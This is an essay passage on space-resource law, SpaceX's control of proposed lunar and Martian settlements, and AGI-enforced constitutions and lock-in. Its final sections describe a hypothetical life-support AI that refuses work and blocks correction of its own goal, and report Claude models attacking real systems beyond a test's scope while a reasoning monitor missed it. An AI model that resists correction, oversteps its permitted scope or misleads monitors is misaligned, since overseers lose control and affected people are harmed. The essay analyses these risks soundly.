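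*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), the July 2025 text by the group's chair and vice-chair, has two parts. The first contains ideas on which members seemed broadly to agree, with disputed words in brackets, and the second contains proposals without such agreement. Most of what a mining company would want to know is in the second part. It includes a clause on extraction that uses almost the same words as the Artemis Accords, a clause that would allow temporary safety zones, and duties to consult other states before starting work and to avoid depleting a deposit.

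The first part mainly restates the Outer Space Treaty but goes further in places. States would have to consider the interests of countries that cannot yet mine in space but may want to later. States would also have to restore a site to its original condition when they finished, "to the greatest extent practicable". If they followed that rule, each site would become available again when its first user left.

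Members could revise the principles as mining develops, though the draft sets no date for this. One member proposed regular reviews, and another proposed a special international body to make sure that states comply. The draft lists possible later work, including rules on how long safety zones may last, an international licensing system and a register of objects built from lunar material. Delegates thus recognize most of the issues that could produce lasting control but have postponed many of them.

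Some of the disagreement is about fairness. Mexico welcomed the first draft in May 2025 but insisted that space activities follow the principles of shared benefit and non-appropriation, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*. The group's October 2025 text did not resolve the dispute over extraction. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) still treats the extraction clause as lacking a common understanding.

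In April 2026 the chair, Steven Freeland, presented a timetable that aimed for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A consolidated draft was due by early September, and the group could meet up to six times before the subcommittee's next session. The first of these meetings was planned for September 24, a date also given in Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026). If the group keeps to its schedule, it will finish the principles before NASA begins deploying power systems on the Moon in 2029. Companies are free to mine in the meantime, although some critics want a moratorium.

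### "Claim that for America"

American officials' statements have sometimes been less careful than American laws. In the summer of 2025, Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary and acting NASA administrator, issued a directive to speed up work on a lunar nuclear reactor. In it, he warned that China and Russia planned one too, and that the first country to install a reactor could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hinder an American base. At a press conference on August 5, he described the part of the Moon with ice and sunlight as the best and added, "We want to get there first and claim that for America."

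Taken literally, this would violate Article II. Nelson and Schuman point out that the directive could have announced a change of policy but did not, so Duffy may only have been careless. They worry more that if senior officials of a leading space power talk about claiming territory, other governments may decide they had better claim some too.

Neither the treaty nor the Accords would let a country close an area to others, so the "keep-out zone" Duffy described would be illegal. He evidently doubted that the law would stop China from creating one. Chinese officials have just as much reason to wonder what an American safety zone around a reactor would mean in practice. Each side could justify hurrying by pointing to the other, as NASA's present administrator, Jared Isaacman, did when he welcomed the delay to China's Chang'e-7 lander.

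On November 3, 2026, Trump issued a proclamation called "The American Declaration of Freedom in Space". It declares the solar system and everything beyond it "the province of all humans" and open to American citizens for exploration, use and a permanent presence. It also promises "American space superiority for all eternity". Cowing (2026) reproduces the full text in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* and asks what the proclamation adds to decades-old treaties.

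The declaration adds very little to the law. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, reports that it gives agencies no instructions and provides no money. It also stays within American law and the country's international obligations, including Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Scott Pace, who directed space policy at the White House during Trump's first term, told Smith that calling space the province of all humans is consistent with the treaty and does not make space a global commons in the legal sense.

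The words "permanent presence" could still matter later. The treaty sets no time limit on a station, and the United States has now said publicly that its citizens may stay permanently. If other governments never object, a future American administration could cite their silence as evidence that permanent occupation is lawful. That argument would be weak if it rested on one proclamation, and would become stronger only if American bases and further statements followed.

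### A company on a sunlit ridge

On most of the Moon, night lasts about two weeks, during which solar panels produce no power. Near the poles the Sun circles close to the horizon, so a few high ridges are lit for most of the year. Some nearby crater floors never get sunlight and are cold enough to preserve ice. A site near both a lit ridge and an icy crater would have power and water. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues estimated that the most constantly lit peaks cover only about one square kilometer in total.

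Suppose that in 2031 an American company puts a row of ten-meter solar masts on one of these ridges and runs a cable to a dark crater a few kilometers away, where its robots dig up ice. Its legal position would be roughly as follows.

| Item | What the company has |
|---|---|
| Masts, cables and robots | Full ownership, even if they stop working |
| Ice it has dug up | Ownership under American law, which some governments might dispute |
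| Ice still in the ground | No ownership; anyone else may dig for it |
| The ridge under the masts | Occupation only |
| The sunlight | Use of it, and grounds to object if someone blocks it |
| The safety zone | A request that others coordinate, with no power to expel them |

The company owns no land, but a Japanese company that wanted to build 200 meters along the ridge in 2036 would run into trouble because its masts would at some point shade the existing ones. The Sun circles the horizon each month and gets only about 1.5 degrees above it at the pole. At that height, a ten-meter mast casts a shadow some 380 meters long on level ground.

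Japan would then have to consult the United States under Article IX. The American company could show exactly how much power it stood to lose. Its masts would also shade the Japanese ones, but those would still be only planned. The treaty does not rank users by date of arrival, but harm to an existing operation is usually easier to prove than harm to a planned one. If the company also made a reasonable request that landers keep their dust away from its panels, it could end up with most of the ridge to itself. Elvis and his colleagues made a similar point about a solar telescope, which would need an undisturbed peak and could therefore give its operator a scientific reason to keep everyone else off it.

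Under the Artemis Accords, the safety zone should end when the operation does. A crewed expedition ends when the crew goes home, but a robotic power station can run for as long as someone replaces its parts. If the company's robots replaced a tenth of the equipment every year, all the equipment from 2031 would be gone by 2041 without the operation ever having stopped. A "temporary" zone can therefore last longer as AI systems make it cheaper to maintain a site without people.

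Other users and investors could make the arrangement harder to change. A research station might buy its electricity from the company and design its heating around that supply. Even if the station's sponsors had once wanted the ridge shared, they would now worry about a power cut. Investors might pay a price for the company that they thought was fair only if it stayed. Like the later landlords of Prince Edward Island, they would have paid for an advantage that someone else had got for free.

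Even if the company went bankrupt, its disused masts could continue to occupy some of the best ground on the Moon. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, they would still belong to the company or its creditors, and the treaty has no rule that would let a newcomer treat them as abandoned. The restoration rule in the UN draft would address this if governments adopted and followed it, but it might not apply to the ridge, because a bracketed passage in Freeland and Ahmed's text excludes solar energy from the definition of space resources. Under that wording, the principles would clearly apply to the ice mine but perhaps not to the power station, which uses the scarcer site.

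Other governments could argue that indefinite exclusive use is appropriation "by means of use or occupation". They could also send inspectors, or land elsewhere on the ridge and insist on free access. But no court could hear the case unless both sides accepted its authority, so the outcome would probably depend on negotiation, which the United States would begin with a working power station on the ridge.

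Its company would still not have title to the ridge. If governments later negotiated an agreement to share it, they might have to compensate the company for its masts and lost business, but they would not have to pay for the land. Prince Edward Island, by contrast, had to buy land from owners whose titles the courts upheld.

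## SpaceX's planned cities on the Moon and Mars

SpaceX has announced plans to build cities on the Moon and Mars. Elon Musk founded the company in 2002 to build rockets and still runs it. Each year since 2023, it has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide, and its Starlink satellites provide internet access on every inhabited continent. On February 2, 2026, it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models and already owned the social network X. SpaceX could therefore supply the rockets that reach a settlement, the network that connects it to Earth and the AI that runs it.

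SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, after describing its plans and ownership to investors in a prospectus. Two versions are SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus is good evidence of who controls the company, because investors can sue over false statements. It is weaker evidence of what the company will build, because it is also meant to sell shares.

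### From Mars to the Moon

For most of its history, SpaceX aimed at Mars. In February 2026, days after the merger, Musk announced that it would focus on building a city on the Moon instead. Ships can leave for the Moon every week or two, but for Mars only about every 26 months, so engineers can correct their mistakes much faster on the Moon. Musk hopes to establish the lunar city within ten years and to start sending material to Mars within seven (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*).

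Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that Musk hopes to take up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base in that decade. Musk admitted that this was an outrageous number when only a dozen or so people have ever been there.

Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told Zimmerman that robots would build the settlement before any humans arrived. He expects satellites to handle most of the robots' computing, because putting a very capable AI system in every robot would make little sense. Cantrell left the company long ago, so this is an informed guess about its plans. If he is right, whoever ran the central computers could redirect every robot in the settlement at once.

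The lunar city would have an industrial purpose. SpaceX wants to run AI on solar-powered satellites and tells investors that it intends to build the satellites in factories on the Moon. Most of each satellite's mass would come from lunar material, while chips and other light parts would come from Earth. A *mass driver*, an electromagnetic track that accelerates cargo to launch speed, would send the finished satellites into space without rockets.

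Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk presented the factories to investors again in August, after the launch business lost $542 million in SpaceX's first quarter as a public company. According to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, SpaceX is also competing for NASA's $10 billion in lunar contracts. Public money may therefore pay for some of the first landings.

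### Musk's share awards and votes

In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that he will receive the full award only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Fortune (2026) put the potential value of the shares at $600 billion or more.

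A second award, of about 302 million shares, depends on SpaceX providing 100 terawatts of computing in space, about 200 times the average electrical output of the United States. SpaceX hopes eventually to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year from Earth. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to reach 100 terawatts, so the award makes little sense unless SpaceX builds something like the lunar factories.

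Musk can already vote all of these shares, although he has met neither goal. They are Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. The awards thus give him about 13 billion votes now.

Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing. SpaceX expected this to fall to 82.4%, or to 82.3% if the banks managing the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. Only they can remove him from the board or from his positions as chairman and chief executive, and because he owns about 91.6% of the Class B shares, nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

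This control could still end before a Martian city exists. Musk was born in 1971, and a Class B share becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner transfers it, except in some transfers that the company's charter permits. But Class B shareholders keep the right to elect most of the board as long as any Class B shares remain. Future residents of a SpaceX city might therefore be governed by Musk's successors, whom they had no part in choosing.

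### Who would govern

SpaceX tells investors in detail how it would move cargo, make fuel and generate power on the Moon and Mars. In describing the lunar economy and its future markets, it does not explain who would make a settlement's laws, run its courts or grant its land, and says only that the "regulatory frameworks" for business beyond Earth are changing rapidly. It sets out much more specific rules for its shareholders, who must take certain disputes to arbitration. The two reported conditions of the Mars award concern the company's value and the colony's size and permanence, so Musk's payment would not depend on whether the million residents governed themselves.

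SpaceX took a position on Martian government in 2020, when Starlink's terms of service asked customers to recognize Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority. Settlers would resolve disputes through principles of self-government, to be established in good faith when they arrived. The clause left open whether the settlers or the company would write those principles. A contract between an internet provider and its customers cannot cancel a treaty, and the United States would remain responsible for SpaceX's activities under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

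In 2026, however, Musk said that Mars would be part of America. Taken literally, this would violate the treaty's ban on national appropriation and be incompatible with a free planet. An American Mars would presumably give residents a constitution with an amendment rule and courts independent of the company, whereas on a free planet they would have only the protections they could negotiate with a company that already owned the buildings. Musk has endorsed both ideas without settling the matter, which leaves him free to choose later.

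At a conference in 2016, Musk also proposed that Martians vote directly on laws, and suggested that it might take 60% of voters to pass a law but only a little over 40% to repeal one. This rule would make bad laws much easier to remove than they were in Rhode Island. It would also let a minority repeal a law that protected other people, as Georgia's would-be slaveholders wanted to do. The rule would apply only to laws, so residents could not use it to change the company's charges for air.

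City AM's opinion piece *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* expresses surprise that SpaceX left out extraterrestrial real estate, which could be an enormous business. Some lawyers think this business would be legal because the Outer Space Treaty forbids only *national* appropriation, which may leave companies free to claim land. Others reply that a company's title is worth little unless a government enforces it, and that a government enforcing exclusive title to Martian land would be appropriating that land. The second view seems stronger, since the ban would be almost meaningless if a company could claim land for itself with its government's protection.

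SpaceX might not need legal title to land on Mars to keep others out. The Hudson's Bay Company relied on a royal grant to exclude others from Rupert's Land, but a company that owns every airlock on Mars can exclude people without owning the ground.

### Air, transport and software

Suppose 5,000 people live in a SpaceX town on Mars and want to buy their air from someone else. They would have to order the equipment from Earth over SpaceX's network, ship it on SpaceX's rockets, and connect it to a power supply that SpaceX's software controls. The company could refuse at any of these steps, or charge so much that nobody tried.

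The distance to Mars makes the software especially important, because people or machines there will have to make every urgent decision. Radio signals take 3 to 22 minutes each way, so an order from Earth to close a door against a leak would arrive 6 to 44 minutes after the leak began. About every 26 months, the Sun also comes between the planets and disrupts radio contact for about two weeks, unless a satellite relays signals around it.

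SpaceX already leaves some urgent decisions to machines. In 2025 its satellites made more than 1,000 automated maneuvers a day to avoid collisions. Running a town on Mars would require harder choices. If a dust storm halved the town's solar power, an AI system might have to cut electricity to the greenhouse, the school or the company's fuel plant. Its choice would depend on its designers' priorities, which residents might never learn. SpaceX tells investors that AI models are "shaped by the values, objectives, and design choices of their creators".

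The signal delay between Earth and Mars rules out steering a robot from Earth, but it hardly limits an owner's power to make rules. Carolina's colonial proprietors waited months for news and depended on settlers who ignored them. The owner of a Martian town could send new instructions within the hour, and the town's machines would carry them out. The owner of a lunar town could even direct its machines live from Earth.

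The United States government could restrain SpaceX. It licenses the company's launches and could stop the supply ships, and SpaceX's headquarters and most of its property are within reach of American courts. But the government depends on SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew all five of NASA's American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station, and 11 of 12 medium and heavy national security missions. Grounding its rockets to help a few thousand people on Mars would disrupt the government's own missions. If the town needed those rockets for food or spare parts, grounding them would hurt the residents first.

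### The case for a privately owned town

The economist Alexander William Salter sees advantages in private ownership, which he described in *Settling the Final Frontier* (2019) and again in his 2026 essay on space settlement. In a *proprietary community*, one owner holds the land and common facilities and provides services such as security under contract. Hotels and shopping centers already work like this on a small scale, and a guest who dislikes one hotel's rules can stay at another.

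Salter's argument depends on consent and incentives. Each resident agrees to the rules by signing a lease, whereas citizens of a state are usually born under a constitution they were never asked to accept. The owner also loses money if bad management drives residents away, because rents fall and the property loses value. A politician who ruins a town may lose an election but does not usually have to pay for the damage.

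MacCallum's ORBIS lease, a model lease for an orbital community, shows how a contract could serve as a founding charter. It rules out taxes, so the owner cannot wait until a resident has built a home and then tax it heavily. Such a lease would have helped the tenants of Prince Edward Island, many of whom improved land that a landlord could take back.

SpaceX has some reason to behave as Salter predicts. To put a million people on Mars in 20 years, it would have to attract about 50,000 a year on average, even if nobody left. Reports of mistreatment would make recruitment much harder. Robots could do most of the work in a Martian town, leaving the company little need for human labor. But the Mars award still gives Musk a reason to want people there, because robots presumably do not count as inhabitants.

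The financial incentive is weaker than in Salter's model. Rents from a small town on Mars would be trivial to a company that took in $18.7 billion in 2025, mostly from Starlink. Musk would also bear only part of any loss from a badly run colony. Fortune's figures imply that his existing stake was worth about 40% of the company at the expected price, so other shareholders would bear more than half of the loss, and they could not outvote him.

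### The cost of leaving

The more it costs residents to leave a settlement, the more its owner can charge them to stay. Suppose returning to Earth costs a resident of Mars $500,000, and the resident expects to stay for ten more years. The owner could raise the yearly charge for air by nearly $50,000, and staying would still be cheaper than leaving. If residents could move to a similar town nearby for $5,000, the owner could raise the yearly charge by only about $500 before they began to leave.

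Returning to Earth would be hard even for residents who could afford it. They might wait two years for the planets to line up and then spend months in transit. People who had lived in Mars's weak gravity for a long time might struggle to readjust to Earth's, which is more than two and a half times as strong. Children born on Mars would never have agreed to the terms of living there, and Earth would be a foreign place to them.

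Salter partly concedes that leaving would be difficult in the early years. Over time, cheaper transport and rival settlements could give residents real alternatives. But the owner would write the leases, lay the pipes and choose the software during those early years. If SpaceX also carried any rival town's passengers and cargo, it could delay the competition that is supposed to restrain it.

A better defense of Salter's position is that recruits would decide on Earth, where they would lose nothing by refusing. Before leaving, they could insist on a fixed price for air, a paid return ticket and an outside arbitrator. These terms would help a great deal if recruits had the bargaining power to get them and a court enforced them against SpaceX's assets on Earth. But no contract could anticipate every emergency, and an arbitrator's ruling might come too late for someone whose air supply was at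 risk.

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who has written and edited several books on liberty beyond Earth, expects space settlements to drift toward tyranny unless their founders work to prevent it. Oxygen in a settlement must be manufactured, and whoever controls the supply could cut it off, which no ruler on Earth can do. One saboteur could also kill everyone in a habitat, which gives the authorities a genuine reason to watch people closely and punish disobedience. Cockell recommends spreading the production of oxygen and other necessities among many producers, so that nobody can rule by controlling them.

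Cockell's argument is about physical dependence, so it applies to an elected council as well as to a company. No direct evidence supports it, since nobody has lived in a permanent space settlement. Crews on submarines and in Antarctic stations accept strict discipline without their countries becoming less free, but they go home after a few months. Those in charge can also depend on residents. If a town needed its engineers to keep everyone alive, the engineers could win concessions by threatening to strike. If AI systems and robots maintained the habitat, the residents would lose that power while remaining just as dependent on its air supply.

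### Whether anyone can build it

SpaceX may never build these cities. It acknowledges that passenger transport to Mars and manufacturing there "do not exist today". In April, Reuters reported that SpaceX had warned investors in an earlier filing that settlements on the Moon and Mars relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable (Wang, 2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that SpaceX's managers expect to fail.

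If each ship carried 100 people, moving a million settlers to Mars would take 10,000 flights. Over 20 years there would be about nine opportunities to leave for Mars, so more than 1,000 passenger ships would have to depart each time, along with many more carrying cargo. By June 2026, Starship, the rocket SpaceX intends to use, had made 12 test flights and had not yet delivered a commercial payload to orbit. The share sale will not pay for such a fleet. Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion SpaceX expected to raise would go to creditors and a purchase of radio spectrum.

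The biology is uncertain too. In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue that people know far too little about having children in space or keeping a sealed habitat alive to start building cities soon. NASA's Curiosity rover measured radiation on the Martian surface at more than ten times the usual yearly limit for radiation workers, so settlers would probably have to live under thick shielding. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona. The oxygen fell from 21% to about 14% in 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in.

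The lunar plan is more credible than the Mars plan, because NASA is already paying for landers and help is only days away. A lunar factory with a few hundred people and many robots would be a remarkable achievement, but far short of a city. A settlement that small could also give its owner more lasting control than a successful city would. A million people on Mars might eventually make their own machines, build their own ships and ignore SpaceX. A small town that couldn't make its own chips, medicines or spare parts would need SpaceX for as long as people lived there.

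## A constitution enforced by AI

A Martian town's rules may change whenever the company that owns it changes its plans, goes bankrupt or gets new owners. AI systems might keep the rules constant if they enforced a written constitution instead of obeying an owner. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to pursue almost any chosen goals faithfully for millions of years. Unlike Carolina's proprietors, founders with AGI would not need settlers' cooperation to enforce their constitution.

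### How it would work

MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought restates the argument as a thought experiment. He imagines a *hegemon*, a country, company or alliance that nobody else can challenge militarily, which wants to keep one constitution in force for good. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the government itself. Alternatively, every police and military robot might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
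3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, and have it check that the working systems still hold their original goals after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the United States Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret it. In a shorter version, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

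Suppose a Martian town's charter bars anyone from holding more than one ice deposit. Two centuries later, one investor controls 40 companies that each hold one deposit. The charter's text doesn't settle whether this is allowed, but the town could reload the AGI its founders trained, describe the case and get a ruling.

An AGI can store far more of the founders' intentions than a document can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. An AGI could discuss thousands of hypothetical cases with the founders before they died.

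Keeping the stored copies accurate is the easiest part. If three copies each have a 1% chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. The copies would have to be far apart, because a fire could damage every copy in one building.

Even with a perfect backup, a working system's goals may shift as it learns about a changing world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit this drift. The institution could reset most systems often and have less experienced copies supervise those that need long experience. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies from the backup, give each the facts in a different order and compare their answers. If an argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could forbid them to consider it. An extremely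 cautious institution could even halt philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also warn that some of these methods might seriously wrong the AI systems, if such systems can be harmed.

### What the argument assumes

For all this to work, several things would have to be true:

- **AGI exists.** It must cost no more than human workers, but it does not have to be superintelligent.
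- **Its goals are the intended ones.** Researchers call this *alignment*, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it.
- **It stays loyal.** Resets and supervision catch any drift before it spreads.
- **It has no stronger rival.** The institution controls enough force and industry to defeat any opponent, and can see threats coming.
- **Someone wants it.** The people who could build such an institution choose to do so, and can agree on what it should enforce.

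Alignment and lasting loyalty are the least certain of these. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires only a relatively easy form of alignment, because human-level systems would be enough and their goals could differ slightly from the founders'. A dominant institution could also use slow, expensive safety methods, because it could ban any competitor that skipped them. It would have this advantage only once it was dominant, so its founders would first have to win power with AI systems they had built under competition.

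An early settlement would depend on supplies from Earth, so it would not meet the condition of having no stronger rival. MacAskill notes that a single country could set up an AGI-enforced constitution within its borders, and that it could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. A settlement's constitution might also last indefinitely if defenders had a large enough advantage over attackers, which is more plausible between stars than between Earth and Mars.

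A dominant institution on Earth, however, would have a strong reason to control settlement. Anyone who left its territory could build a rival civilization, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might have to prevent unauthorized space travel, at least until its own machines controlled everything within reach. It could close off Mars by restricting travel, without making rules for the people who lived there.

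Two rivals could also lock in an agreement together. They could build AI systems to enforce a treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems to check that they would uphold it. MacAskill thinks both sides might want this to avoid a war. The United States and China could divide the Moon's ice this way, but countries without a space program might then find it almost impossible to renegotiate the division.

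### What would stop changing, and what would not

A government would no longer lose the values of its rulers and officials when they died. It is unclear how much this matters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without aging, the average dictator would have held power for only four more years, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

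Replacing disloyal officials with machines would probably make a bigger difference. Coups often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, and Georgia's ban on slavery failed partly because local officials ignored smuggling. Machines that shared the institution's goal would not join a coup, stand aside during one, or ignore smuggling.

Surveillance would also be affordable. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, chips that roughly matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, assigning one AI watcher to each of 5,000 Martian residents would cost about $440 million a year, and computing has historically become at least six times cheaper every decade. MacAskill suggests that a ruler might not need surveillance, because most of the population could be AI systems designed to approve of the regime.

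Knowledge would no longer disappear when an archive burned or an expert died. New inventions could still upset the institution, unless it halted research or civilization had already discovered all the important technologies.

Outsiders and hackers would remain threats. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because one attack could do much more damage where power is centralized. Storing identical copies in many places protects against fire but not against a flaw they all share.

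The constitution could also allow change, for example through elections. Residents of a town with a good amendment rule might want machines to protect that rule from a would-be dictator.

### Lock-in escape velocity

The hegemon would not need all of this at the start if it could reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, where it uses each period in power to secure a longer one.

The table shows the chance that each of three imaginary regimes would still be in power. The first has a 1% risk of overthrow every year. For the other two, the risk is set by period. The first period lasts 10 years, and each later one is twice as long as the one before. The second regime's risk is 10% in every period, while the third's starts at 10% and halves each period. The figures are an original illustration, not a forecast.

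| Risk of overthrow | After 70 years | After 10,230 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 49% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% per period, with periods doubling | 73% | 35% | 0 |
| 10% at first, halving as periods double | 83% | 81% | 81% |

All three regimes start out about equally secure, since a 1% yearly risk adds up to 9.6% over the first decade. But the first has only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. The second still has a 17% chance of surviving after 1.3 million years, though it will eventually fall because its risks add up without limit. The third will probably never fall, because its risks of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never add up to more than 20%.

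The third regime has about a 19% chance of ever falling, and 17 of those 19 percentage points come from the first 70 years, so its opponents would have about one lifetime to stop it. If it survives that long, its chance of lasting forever is above 97%.

To last, a regime would have to keep reducing every kind of risk. Toby Ord estimates that the chance of a natural catastrophe ending civilization is about one in 10,000 per century. If a regime could not reduce that risk, its chance of lasting a million years would be at most 37%, even with no human enemies. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten civilization mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years, and that machines could keep running on nuclear power. Self-sufficient settlements on other worlds would reduce the risk further.

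States have not historically become safer with age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied how long premodern states lasted, using methods that researchers normally apply to human death rates. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* gives the sample as 324 states over five millennia. Their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. Companies do no better, since their death rate does not seem to depend on age, according to research that the economist Robin Hanson cites in *Will World Government Rot?*

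AGI might remove some causes of decline, such as disloyal officials. But Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing inequality, environmental damage and exploitative institutions may have weakened old states. A government that nobody can remove could make all three worse.

### Deliberate and accidental entrenchment

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, distinguishes two ways AGI could make a system of government permanent. People could use AGI to enforce rules they designed, or AGI systems could set up lasting institutions to serve their own goals.

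People in the AI industry have worried about deliberate entrenchment for years. In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote to Elon Musk, who was then helping to run it, about avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". Their email, quoted in a political economist's essay, *The Enlightened Absolutists*, advised against any plan to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They objected to the structure regardless of what Musk intended, and the same objection applies to a settlement whose owner nobody can dismiss.

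Values can become entrenched by accident, without an ambitious ruler. Suppose developers train an AI system to run a Martian town's life support and keep the residents safe. In training, the safest choice is nearly always the one that uses the least power, so the system learns to save power instead. For years both goals lead to the same choices, so nobody can tell that the system learned the wrong one. Then the residents want to build a second greenhouse, and the system refuses. It also blocks an update that would correct its goal, because the corrected system would use more power.

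The stored copies would make this worse. The original system has the same fault, so if the residents reloaded it as a check, it would confirm that nothing had drifted. MacAskill's third and fourth steps protect whatever goal the first copy has, even one that nobody meant to give it.

If the owner can always retrain the AI, the owner can correct its faults but can also turn it against the settlement's residents. Making retraining impossible would prevent a would-be dictator from taking over the AI, but its faults would also become permanent. The power to correct the AI would therefore have to be shared, so that no one person controls it.

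Lock-in could happen even if alignment fails. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if developers keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, the likely result is rule by AI systems with unintended goals rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

### How well present models keep to their goals

Anthropic has its own constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It published a revised version in January 2026, according to Reason (2026). Anthropic can rewrite this constitution, which makes it very different from a permanent one, but researchers can use it to measure how closely an AI system follows a written charter. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered to the constitution better than the model it replaced, and in July that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high.

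Models that usually follow their instructions can still fail badly in unfamiliar situations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told to attack a practice target in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic mainly faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing their task recklessly.

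Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. Researchers replayed its incident with clearer signs that the target was real, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The tests also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, and the company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

But Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also had to correct its first account, which had accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. In a later re-creation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That month Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

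Two findings bear on whether AI systems could check one another. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. This supports Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's idea of consulting copies that have not been through the same experience. But one of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. A supervisor can make the same mistake as the system it supervises, particularly if it relies on that system's account of events.

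These failures make deliberate lock-in harder for now. A founder who wanted a constitution enforced for centuries could not safely rely on a model that misreads its situation when an accurate reading would require it to stop working. But the same failures make accidental lock-in more likely if people give such models lasting power anyway. Better alignment would reduce the danger from faulty goals but give would-be dictators a more reliable tool.

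Anthropic could also study its models' failures and train newer ones that did better. That is much harder with an AI system that controls the police and has orders to prevent its own replacement.

### Can anyone fix values this way?

The most obvious difficulty is that founders cannot foresee every case. A stored AGI helps, but it has to learn how the world has changed before it can judge new cases, and what it learns may change its mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose tests for telling drift from sensible adaptation. Drift is likely if a ruling plainly contradicts the original instructions, if an uninformed copy rejects the ruling after hearing an accurate summary, or if the ruling depends on the order in which the copies hear the arguments.

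These tests can detect a problem without solving it. Suppose a charter gives every resident one vote, and 200 years later a resident makes 1,000 digital copies of herself. Originals that hear first about how the copies live and work might give them votes, while originals that hear first about the coming election might refuse. The founders meant neither answer, because they never considered the question and their concept of a resident did not cover it.

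The institution could settle a dispute over the constitution's meaning by picking a tolerable compromise and forbidding anyone to reopen the matter. This would make the institution stable, so a constitution enforced by AI could last a very long time even if philosophers are right that no text has a fixed meaning. But the institution would no longer be carrying out the founders' wishes, and residents might be bound by an arbitrary ruling that nobody had ever wanted.

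A reader of Forethought's shorter version suggested that if several undying institutions with conflicting values competed, something like natural selection would decide the outcome. This is a good objection to any claim that AGI alone makes the future predictable. It has less force if one institution dominates, if defense is much easier than attack, or if the rivals bind themselves with a treaty. The argument for lock-in depends on at least one of these conditions, and the invention of AGI doesn't guarantee any of them.

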